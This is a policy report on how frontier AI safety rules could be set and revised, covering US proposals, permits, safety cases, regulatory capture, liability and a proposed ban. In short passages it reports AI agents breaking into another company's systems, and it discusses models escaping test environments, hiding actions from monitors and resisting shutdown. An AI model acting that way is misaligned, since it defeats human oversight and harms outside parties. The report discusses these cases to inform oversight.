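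### A floor that a regulator sets

In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for a US federal law. The law would cover developers that train a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training models in the past year. The regulator would review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a capability threshold.

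Each developer would publish a safety framework, as the American state laws already require, but the framework would have to meet minimum federal standards. It would cover five areas: biological, nuclear and similar weapons, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, harmful manipulation, and models that act autonomously or escape control. For each area, the developer would explain how it tests its models, which results would make it act, and when it would notify the government. The regulator could add areas, but only Congress could remove any of the original five.

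The regulator would revise the minimum standards periodically, using developers' own commitments, government testing, independent research and its examiners' findings. ARI explicitly rejects setting the standards at the average of what companies do. Existing practice would show the regulator what is feasible without limiting what it can require. If A demonstrated that 99% is possible, the regulator could require every developer to match it, or require 99.5% if it thought 99% was still too dangerous.

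This gives the regulator a way to deal with a careless industry, but it loses one of the main advantages of a best-practice standard. If nobody has ever reached 99.5%, the regulator can't point to a company that has, and it might be asking for something impossible. Under ARI's plan, if the developer and the government disagree over whether a safeguard is good enough, further work or release should stop until they resolve it. A mistaken standard could therefore do serious harm by needlessly halting work or a release.

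### The no-lowering rule

Under ARI's proposal, a new standard could never give the public less protection than the last one. ARI wants this rule to stop developers from backing out of their safety commitments, which they can now do by rewriting their own policies.

The rule protects the level of safety but lets the technical details change. Suppose a standard requires two trained people to review every suspicious biology request, and an automatic system later catches more of the dangerous requests than the reviewers did. The regulator could then drop the requirement for human reviewers, because the public would be at least as safe.

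But someone has to measure the level of safety. Suppose developers must block at least 96% of attacks on this year's test. Two years later, attackers have better methods, and even the best developer blocks only 85% on a harder test. A new minimum of 84% might require much more work than the old 96%, but it looks like a reduction, and a developer's opponents could challenge it in court. The regulator would have to show how scores on the two tests compare, or keep running the old test alongside the new one.

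A no-lowering rule also makes mistakes hard to correct. If the regulator sets a floor so high that models refuse to help vaccine researchers, lowering it would probably let through a few more dangerous requests. The rule seems to forbid this, even if the research would save more lives. A regulator that knows it can't lower its floors later may start with low ones.

The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. This forces legislators to look at the evidence, and ARI wants each part of the system reviewed before the deadline. But the expiry date is in tension with the no-lowering rule, because the regulator could not reduce protection by even one percentage point, while Congress could remove all of it by not renewing the scheme.

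### Checking the standard

Government staff would check whether each developer follows its own framework and whether that framework meets the federal standards. The yearly audit in Illinois will cover roughly the first of these.

ARI would let independent verifiers take over much of the first check once there are enough qualified ones. At first, the developer would choose one verifier to work alongside the government's examiners. Eventually, each developer would have two verifiers for each area, one it chose and one the government assigned. The government would always do the second check itself, and it would keep doing some of the first so that its staff didn't lose the skill.

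Developers would also report every quarter on how far they had automated their own AI research, with an extra report within four business days of an important change. ARI wants these reports because faster research could make the standards out of date before their next review. In urgent cases, senior officials could order a developer to stop work on a dangerous model or withdraw it. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

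### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law imposes a duty that stays current without a list of best techniques. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually describe this duty as reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

The test comes from a 1949 case about a miner who died when part of an underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it, and can refuse a precaution only if that sacrifice is *grossly* disproportionate to the risk. An employer must therefore still take a precaution whose burden slightly outweighs its benefit. In the 1980s, British nuclear inspectors suggested that costs might reasonably be about twice the benefit where the risk to the public was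 low, and up to ten times where it was high.

Inspectors usually ask whether the company follows established good practice in its industry before they make such a calculation. A company that doesn't will need a convincing reason. But ALARP can require more than good practice. Developer A meets the American floor once it reaches 96%, whereas under ALARP it would have to add a cheap filter that raised its result from 99% to 99.5%, even if no competitor had one. If the price of a precaution falls far enough, ALARP makes it compulsory without any change in the law.

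Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* finds the same logic in the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software for sorting job applicants or controlling a power grid. Providers of these systems must take account of the state of the art and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. As better methods appear, a risk that was acceptable last year may no longer be acceptable. His example is a rare fault that could cause a power cut. If others have solved the problem in similar systems, the provider must solve it too. If nobody knows how, the provider can argue that the risk is acceptable for now.

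Teichmann treats the Act's phrase "as far as possible" as another way of expressing ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). The comparison is useful but inexact because the Act's phrase, read literally, leaves out cost. English law treats "practicable" as a stricter duty than "reasonably practicable" for the same reason.

ALARP is attractive for frontier AI because it doesn't require a large group of companies to compare. But it does require an estimate of the risk, and the worst AI risks are very hard to estimate. Suppose a $5 million safeguard would halve the yearly chance of a disaster that would cost $10 billion. If that chance is now 1 in 100, the safeguard prevents $50 million of harm a year on average, so the developer must buy it. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the safeguard prevents only $50,000 a year on average, and its cost is 100 times the benefit.

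A mining company can estimate the chance of a collapse from years of accident records. An AI developer has no such records for disasters that have never happened, so it and its regulator could agree about what a safeguard does but disagree about whether the law requires it. British law requires the employer to prove that a further precaution was not reasonably practicable. Under the same rule, an AI developer that couldn't show the risk was small would have to adopt the safeguard.

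## The case for permits before training or release

Under every standard described so far, a developer can start a training run without asking anyone, and the regulator steps in only if it later finds a breach. A permit requires the developer to show that its precautions are good enough before the run starts.

### The argument for asking first

In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The law then allowed the sale after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety data were inadequate and kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. While she waited for better data, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 children, few of them in the United States. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that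 no new drug could be sold until the FDA had approved it.

The harm was permanent, and the company that wanted to sell the drug also held the evidence about it. The case for AI permits rests on the same two points. Nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them or a thief has copied them. The threat of paying compensation doesn't fully deter a developer from taking such risks, because a company worth $20 billion can lose at most $20 billion, whether it causes $30 billion of damage or $3 trillion.

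A permit also removes the incentive to stay ignorant that worried Ball and Ramakrishnan, because an applicant that skips the safety tests has no results to submit and can't train or release its model.

None of this justifies permits for ordinary software. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, its owner can repair and pay for the damage. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues proposed licensing frontier models only where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation look inadequate. They thought licensing that year's models might burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

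### The parts of a permit

The applicant describes what it plans to do and gives evidence that it can do so safely. If the authority agrees, it grants a permit with conditions, such as a limit on training compute or a duty to test the model every month. The permit usually expires on a fixed date, and the holder then has to apply again under the standards in force at that time. Before the permit expires, the authority may be able to reopen it and change its conditions. It can revoke the permit if the holder breaks the conditions or the danger turns out to be greater than expected.

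The law also has to assign the burden of proof. The authority normally refuses a permit if the applicant's evidence is unclear. But when the authority wants to reopen or revoke a permit, it often bears the burden itself, because the holder has by then spent money in reliance on the permit. A mistaken approval may therefore be hard to correct unless the permit expires soon.

US merger law uses a milder version of a permit system. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days. The merger can go ahead if officials do nothing, and they normally have to go to court to block it. An AI law could treat training runs the same way, which would be quick but would put the burden of proof on the government. Thalidomide might well have gone on sale in America under a similar 60-day rule for new drugs if its reviewer had been less stubborn.

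### How existing permits cope with new standards

**Industrial air permits** expire, so regulators can update them at renewal. Besides the construction permit described earlier, a large American factory needs a Clean Air Act operating permit, which lasts at most five years. The company must apply for renewal at least six months before the permit expires, and the authority then adds any rules introduced since the permit was issued. If a new federal requirement arrives when the permit has three or more years left, the authority must reopen the permit and add the requirement within 18 months. If less time is left, it can wait until renewal.

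A company that applies for renewal on time can keep operating under its old permit until the authority decides. This protects it from slow officials, but a backlog of renewals also keeps old permit conditions in force.

**Nuclear licences** give the holder much more protection. An American power reactor's first licence lasts 40 years, and its owners invest billions of dollars relying on it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore limits its own power to demand changes later, under its backfit rule. Under the version adopted in 1988, the commission can require a change at a licensed plant only if the change would substantially increase public protection and the increase justifies the cost. It must set out its analysis in writing. It can skip this test if the plant is breaking existing rules, or if the change is necessary for "adequate protection", the minimum safety that every plant must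 have regardless of cost.

The category matters in practice. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the commission ordered American plants to obtain portable pumps and generators. Because it treated the equipment as necessary for adequate protection, it didn't have to show that the benefits justified the cost. But it never required filters on the emergency vents of reactors similar to those at Fukushima. Its staff had recommended the filters even though the quantifiable benefits were smaller than the cost.

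A company that significantly changes a medical device normally has to apply to the FDA again, which is awkward for software that improves with new data. A 2022 law lets the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device, so the company can make the planned changes without applying again. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will make and test each one, and their benefits and risks.

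For example, the plan for software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina might let the company retrain it on images from two more brands of camera and release the new version, provided it still finds at least 90% of cases in a fixed test set. If the company wants the software to detect glaucoma too, it has to apply again, because the plan doesn't cover a new use.

### Safety cases

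In many dangerous industries, the application includes a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain has required them for offshore oil and gas platforms since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator writes the safety case and can't run the platform until the regulator accepts it.

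A safety case starts with a claim and breaks it into smaller claims that someone can check. For a reinforcement learning run, the main claim might be that the model won't cause serious harm outside the developer's computers. The developer could support it by showing that the model isn't skilled enough to break out of its test environment, that the barriers would hold if it tried, or that monitors would catch an attempt in time. Each of these needs its own evidence, which for the barriers could be a report from hackers hired to attack them. A reviewer can then look for weak evidence, such as monitor tests run only on a less capable model that was worse at hiding what it did.

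Safety cases work badly if nobody looks for weaknesses in them. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing 14 people. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe and treated the work as paperwork.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that safety cases should precede frontier reinforcement learning runs. That summer it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, after its agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold while it did smaller-scale training and tests to assess the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. A safety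 case would contain results like these. But a company that approves its own safety case can lower the standard, so the requirement amounts to a permit only if someone outside the company can reject it.

### One model at five points

Suppose a developer plans a model called Larch. Pre-training starts on 1 March 2027 and takes five months, and reinforcement learning takes two more. Staff start using Larch in October, customers get it in December, and an update in March 2028 lets it operate a user's computer.

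Before the training run, there is no model to test, but the authority can inspect the developer's security and look at results from its earlier and smaller models. It can also require the developer to make a forecast, for example that Larch will solve between 20% and 35% of a set of difficult hacking tasks, and to list the results that would make it stop. Evidence about security will be much firmer at this stage than evidence about capability. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a licence before training could require a risk assessment and a register of safety incidents.

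**During the run**, the developer can test a saved copy of the partly trained model while training continues. The permit could require this each time the compute used doubles, and again before reinforcement learning begins, when a safety case would be due. If a saved copy solves 55% of the hacking tasks, the forecast was wrong, and the permit could require a pause until the developer has reassessed the risks. Developers' own policies typically include testing during training already, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, so this condition would partly make a voluntary commitment mandatory.

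**Before internal use**, the authority needs to know which systems Larch will be able to reach, who will monitor it, and whether it respects limits in tests. These tests won't catch everything. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model for very long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, added new tests and closer monitoring, then restored limited access. The authority could apply the same caution by issuing a permit that lets 50 employees use Larch at first, and more after a month without a serious incident.

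**Before release**, the model is finished, so the authority can demand full tests of its capabilities and safeguards, including by outside evaluators. How strict the authority should be depends on the form of release. If Larch stays on the developer's computers, the authority can revoke the permit later. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the permit is the authority's last decision that has much effect, and the evidence should cover what Larch could do after someone has removed its safeguards with further training.

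**After an update**, a change control plan could save most of the work of reapplying. The release permit might approve in advance any update that makes Larch faster or reduces its mistaken refusals, as long as it still passes the same tests. The March update would need a new application, because a model that can operate a computer can do harm in ways the old tests didn't cover.

### A new standard in the middle of a run

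Suppose that on 1 June 2027, three months into Larch's pre-training, the authority adopts a stricter security standard because someone has stolen another developer's weights. To comply, Larch's developer would have to pause training for 21 days. Its 50,000 chips cost $2 an hour each, so the idle time would cost $2.4 million a day, or about $50 million in total.

Under the air-permit approach, the result depends on when the training permit expires. If it has nine months left, the authority reopens it and sets a deadline. If it expires at the end of July, the authority waits, and Larch meets the new standard before reinforcement learning starts.

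Under the backfit approach, the authority compares the cost of new measures with their benefit. Suppose a theft would do $10 billion of harm and the measures cut its probability from 2% to 1%. The expected benefit is $100 million, about twice the cost, so the authority can require them. If they cut the probability only from 0.4% to 0.2%, the expected benefit is $20 million, which is less than the cost, and Larch finishes under the old standard unless the authority decides that adequate protection requires the change.

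A change control plan would set out in advance how the developer could upgrade its security during a training run, perhaps by moving the work to better-protected computers in stages. That might make the interruption much shorter, but the plan would not cover changes that nobody foresaw.

OpenAI imposed a similar change on itself in 2026. It raised the security standard for work involving its Astra models after determining that they might have a critical level of cyber capability. In August, a significant number of training and testing jobs involving those models were still on hold until staff could move them to the new environments, and OpenAI gave priority to moving safety work. A rich developer can evidently survive a new standard that applies to work already under way, though OpenAI chose both the standard and the timing.

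The backfit rule suits reactors better than AI models. Its main purpose is to protect an investment that takes decades to pay off, whereas a frontier model may be out of date within a year or two. A sensible compromise might be to apply a new standard at the next scheduled test, and earlier only if the authority finds an urgent danger. The developer would then know when its permit could change, and an old standard would remain in force for weeks or months rather than decades.

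### Three proposals for American law

No US law requires a permit to train or release a model, but the federal government came close to imposing that requirement in June 2026, when it placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models. Access to them stopped on 12 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called this an abrupt "de facto licensing regime" and argued that it made federal legislation urgent.

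The table compares the 2023 licensing proposal with two later ones, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and a draft bill that Anthropic began showing to members of Congress in 2026.

| | Licensing proposal (2023) | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | General-purpose models that could have severely dangerous capabilities | Models above 10^26 operations, with higher tiers based on revenue and spending | The largest developers, if it follows the company's June framework |
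| Power to revise the rules | Standards that experts, companies and others keep refining | A Commerce Department official sets minimum requirements and can raise the thresholds | Almost none |
| Grounds for stopping a model | Failure to meet the safety standards | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent catastrophic risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control |
| Who decides | The licensing authority | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
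| Status | A research paper, never a bill | In committee | A private draft |

**The 2023 proposal** is the only one of the three that would require real permits. Anderljung and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, mainly discuss a licence to deploy a model widely, similar to drug approval. They add that a licence to develop a model may also be necessary, because it could be stolen or used internally before it needs a deployment licence. The US already requires special certificates for experimental aircraft, and registration and inspections for laboratories that handle certain dangerous pathogens.

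**The FRONTIER Act** is the safety part of Obernolte and Trahan's Great American AI Act, which they split into separate bills. A developer is "large" if it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. The thresholds for "very large" are $5 billion and $10 billion, respectively. A large developer would have to register every year to develop or operate a frontier model, but registration covers details such as ownership and contact information, as it does in New York. The penalty for not registering is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which such a company could easily afford.

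A very large developer must hire an independent verifier that holds a government licence with safety conditions. The verifier reports at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions are adequate, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. To get a licence, the verifier must explain how its methods will keep pace with the technology, and the government must revoke the licence if the technology makes those methods obsolete. The standard can therefore change without a new rule each time, but its strictness will depend heavily on the verifiers.

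An Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and review them at least once a year. The official would also review the thresholds at least every two years, but could only raise them. If better methods made it possible to build a dangerous model with 3 × 10^25 operations, only Congress could extend the law to it.

The bill lets developers go ahead unless the government stops them. If the Secretary of Commerce makes a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, he can suspend a model's development, release or internal use by a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer can demand a hearing, but it can't go to court before a final order except on constitutional claims. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it on new findings. The orders also cover modified versions of the suspended model and any model whose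 later training relies heavily on its outputs. A developer that ignores an order faces penalties of up to $10 million a day.

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September, Obernolte was hoping for a November hearing and thought the pieces of the original package could be recombined in time for a full House vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

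**Anthropic's draft** makes it much harder to stop a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. The risk would have to be foreseeable, imminent and on the scale set in California's SB 53 (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage). Mother Jones objects that the government couldn't act against a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. The FRONTIER Act uses the same numbers, so the objection applies to it too.

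Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, collected mostly hostile reactions to the draft. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that the department would have to show in detail why nothing else could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer. He also thought the draft would stop states from suspending models, which would presumably rule out the emergency shutdown power proposed in California. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but said it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and provided for almost no rulemaking. He also criticised it for not licensing outside evaluators, which would let developers pick the least demanding one.

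But Bullock saw a reason to limit these powers, since a president who disliked an AI company could abuse them. Anthropic has some grounds for that fear after what happened in June. The two bills guard against different failures. People could die if the government has to go to court first when a model is days away from helping someone release a pathogen. But under the FRONTIER Act, officials who invent a danger to punish a company could keep its model suspended for weeks before a judge reviews the evidence. ARI's plan, in which an urgent order lapses after 72 hours unless a court extends it, deals with both problems better than either bill, provided a judge can assess the evidence in that time.

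Anthropic says the draft reflects its June framework. On 5 November, Baker Botts still described the draft as early, private and one of several competing proposals.

### How long approvals take

The main objection to permits, apart from the claim that licensing protects established companies, is that they cause long waits. Evidence from other sectors partly supports this. The owners of two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a licence in March 2008 and got it in February 2012. In 1993 the FDA took about 27 months to approve a typical non-urgent new drug. A 27-month wait would be unreasonable for Larch, which takes seven months to train.

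How long a delay is worth accepting depends on how common dangerous models are. Suppose a three-month review of each new model costs society $2 billion in delayed benefits, and a dangerous model would do $500 billion of damage. If the review catches half of the dangerous models, it pays for itself when more than 1 model in 125 is dangerous. If it took two weeks and caught just as many, it would pay for itself at about 1 in 800. Nobody knows how common dangerous models are, so a fast review makes the case for permits much stronger.

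Other approvals are much faster. American law gives the aviation regulator 180 days to decide on a space launch licence, and most mergers clear review within the 30-day waiting period. In 2020 the FDA authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine for emergency use three weeks after the application. It had announced beforehand what the trials had to show, and it put other work aside. An AI regulator could similarly agree on the tests before training starts and read the results as they come in.

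More money also helps reduce delays. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted target dates for its decisions. By 2001 the typical non-urgent approval took about 14 months. But in 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved just before the deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the analysis. If the analysis is right, setting deadlines without hiring enough reviewers reduces delays but leads to more mistakes.

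The size of the queue also depends on what needs approval. Suppose seven developers each make ten applications a year, and the regulator has six teams that can each review ten a year. It receives 70 applications a year and decides 60, so after three years 30 are waiting and a new applicant waits about six months. If half the applications are for updates that a change control plan could cover, only 35 a year need a full review, and the same staff can handle them with time to spare. The regulator would still need people who understand the technology well enough to approve those plans, and Anderljung and colleagues warn that a regulator without such people is easier for industry to capture.

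## The case against regularly revised binding rules

Critics reject regularly revised binding rules for opposite reasons. Some want fewer binding rules because they expect such rules to delay useful models and protect the leading companies. Others think adjustable rules are too weak for a technology that could escape human control.

### The queue objection

David Sacks was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and chairs the president's council of science advisers. In August he used the social network X to attack the idea of an AI regulator, which he called "a DMV for AI" after the state offices where Americans wait for driving licences. According to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026), he predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". He also said a regulator would handicap the US against China, which would not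 adopt the same constraints.

This objection is strongest against permits. The EU's AI Act and the three state laws let developers release a frontier model without approval, so they create no queue. Critics can still reasonably fear that a legislature will add an approval step later. How long developers waited would then depend on the regulator's staff and methods, since approvals in other industries have taken from three weeks to four years. Since 2023, China has made companies register public chatbots and assess their security before launch, though mainly because of political content.

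### Regulatory capture

Sacks also questions the motives of companies that ask for regulation. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the leading developers to slow down together and let outside evaluators work in their offices. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reports Sacks's reply that the two companies lead the field and can slow down without anyone's permission. He accused them of wanting an exemption from antitrust law, an approval process that overrides product liability, and evaluators to police competitors who "aren't even at the frontier". If they demanded their preferred rules in return for slowing down, he would consider that a bid for "regulatory capture".

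Capture means that an industry gains control of its regulator and uses it for its own benefit. The economist George Stigler set out the theory in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million customers $1 a year, and the money is split equally among five companies. No customer will spend a day fighting over a dollar, but each company will pay lobbyists to keep a rule that earns it $20 million a year, so officials hear mostly from the companies.

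Stigler concluded that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, and that one of the favours they want most is protection from new competitors. He pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not admitted any new major airlines since 1938. He also found that in the 1930s, American states tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so competed less with trucks.

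Later research found that capture occurs but is far from universal. In 1978 Congress began to end the board's control over routes and fares, although most large airlines opposed the change. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. But Sumit Agarwal and three colleagues (2014) compared state and federal examiners who took turns supervising the same banks, and found that the federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often. They attributed the state examiners' leniency largely to concern for the local economy, and found no evidence that those examiners were hoping for jobs at the banks.

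A rule can also help large companies even if they have not captured the regulator. Garrett Johnson and two colleagues found that websites' use of outside technology suppliers fell by 15% within a week of the EU's data protection law taking effect in 2018. The sites dropped small suppliers more readily than large ones, so Google and Facebook gained market share, although the overall effect faded by the end of the year. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013) that a benefit to big companies is not enough to prove capture. A critic must also show that the policy departs from the public interest and that the industry pushed it there.

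By that standard, nobody has yet shown regulatory capture in the AI laws, but the conditions for it are present. The subject is technical, the companies hold most of the information, and officials can earn far more by joining them. Regular revision increases the risk because each review is another chance to lobby, often after the public has lost interest. A company with a large Washington office can take part in every review, but a start-up with 30 employees probably can't.

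Putting the rules in a statute doesn't remove this problem, because companies can lobby legislators too, as the banks did before Congress raised the Dodd-Frank threshold. Captured officials may also weaken the rules rather than tighten them. That would harm small competitors less, but the public would lose protection.

### Developers below the threshold

For a developer that is now exempt, an agency's power to change a threshold may matter more than the threshold's current value. Suppose a start-up with $20 million in revenue trains a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the states' threshold of 10^26, and publishes the weights. If an agency could lower the threshold to 10^25, the start-up might face $5 million a year in audits and paperwork. That is a quarter of its revenue, but 0.01% of the revenue of a company that takes in $50 billion. Investors may worry about this even if the agency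 never uses its power.

Developers of open-weight models also worry that if a regulator revised the rules to require them to monitor users or withdraw a model, it would in effect ban them from publishing the weights of covered models.

Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, argues that large companies can easily absorb the fixed cost of audits and start-ups can't. Critics can also point out that Anthropic has proposed a compute threshold that is a tenth of the states'. Amodei replies that his company tries "very hard" to write proposals that slow down the leading developers and help smaller ones. Anthropic's combined test exempts the start-up in the example unless it spends more than $1 billion a year on research.

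Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though big chains find food safety rules easier to follow. The comparison is imperfect because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. But since frontier training is so expensive, compliance adds fairly little to the cost of entering that market. The danger is greater for small developers far behind the frontier, because a lower threshold could suddenly cover them.

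Legislators can reduce this danger by limiting the power to revise the rules, for example with a minimum training cost like SB 1047's or the FRONTIER Act's rule that officials may only raise the thresholds. Allowing only increases gives small developers more certainty, but it means that only Congress can extend the rules to dangerous models that are cheap to train.

### Voluntary commitments

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four commitments. Each company promises to:

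1. monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking into other systems
2. give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them too
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the work and make sure that someone fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices. They can therefore update their precautions as soon as they learn something new, without waiting for a rulemaking or a vote. The agreement creates no new legal duties for smaller developers and no new agency that the industry could capture.

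*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Two companies could therefore both pass their audits after very different tests, and a company that ignored a bad audit would face no penalty under the accord. The joint meetings also revive the concern about capture, since six large companies would be writing standards that customers may later expect every company to meet. The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves.

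Small developers don't necessarily like voluntary schemes either. In August the White House and a group of AI companies reviewed the administration's draft framework for testing models before release. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Developers who haven't seen the framework can't prepare for its tests, and Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy with the secrecy.

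The government may also interfere with companies even without binding rules. Earlier in 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to expand access to its Mythos model. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* objects that officials had no specific legal authority to block a release and no concrete threshold for doing so. In June the government went further with its export controls on two Anthropic models. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* compares this to a country that has no drug regulator, panics over a drug's first serious side effects and bans it indefinitely. With a published threshold, Anthropic would at least have known beforehand what might trigger government action.

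### Liability after harm

Sacks's preferred alternative is product liability, which makes a company pay for the harm its product causes. He says that Anthropic and OpenAI already face "massive" exposure if their models enable a seriously damaging cyberattack. Liability requires no threshold and lets developers choose their own precautions.

Liability law can also keep up with technology. In 1932, an American court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for losing coal barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the court found that they were cheap and available. An AI developer might likewise have to pay for failing to use a cheap new safeguard.

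The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984 that liability works better than regulation when companies know more about their risks than the regulator does. Another advantage is that courts deal only with cases where someone has suffered harm, while a regulator has to supervise everyone. But liability works badly when a company can't pay for the whole harm or is likely to escape a lawsuit.

Liability therefore suits many ordinary failures. If a coding model deletes a customer's database, the customer knows which model did it and can estimate the loss, and the developer can pay. The developer has a good reason to prevent the next failure, unless its contract excludes liability.

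Suppose a developer worth $20 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $20 million a year. A safeguard that removes the risk for $100 million a year would save society ten times its cost, but it would save the company only a fifth of its cost. The Townhall column says that liability scales with what a product does, which is true only until the damage exceeds what the company owns. Liability therefore gives the weakest incentive to small companies, which compute and revenue thresholds also tend to exempt.

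Insurance can help cover liability for accidents. American nuclear law requires reactor owners to buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund, which together provide about $16 billion for an accident. But Congress didn't rely on liability alone, since it also requires reactors to have a licence.

If a terrorist used three chatbots, a textbook and an open-weight model that someone else had modified, the victims might never be able to prove which developer contributed to the attack. A court might also put most of the blame on the terrorist.

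The EU is making it easier to claim compensation. From 9 December 2026, EU law will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Victims will have to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. Only individuals can claim under these rules, so a power company hit by a cyberattack would need another legal basis. The EU has also kept the AI Act, so it uses liability alongside regulation.

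Sacks's concern that an approval process could override liability has some basis. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's full approval of a medical device blocks many lawsuits under state law. A year later the Court allowed a patient to sue over a drug's warnings even though the FDA had approved them. The statutes differed, so a legislature that wants both regulation and liability can write both into the law.

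### A ban instead of a threshold

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had safety rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

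The department would monitor frontier models throughout their life and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting a shutdown command. People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution and a permanent end to their business (MeriTalk, *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

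In the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a copy of the sponsors' announcement, Sanders says that people racing towards a cliff should brake, not just ease off the accelerator. This is also an argument against adjustable rules, which can gradually permit a dangerous activity. Suppose a model can work alone for one day, and each new model can work alone for twice as long as the last. The regulator compares each new model with its predecessor, finds a modest increase in risk and approves it under slightly stricter conditions. After five approvals, a model can work alone for 32 days, though no official decided that this was safe.

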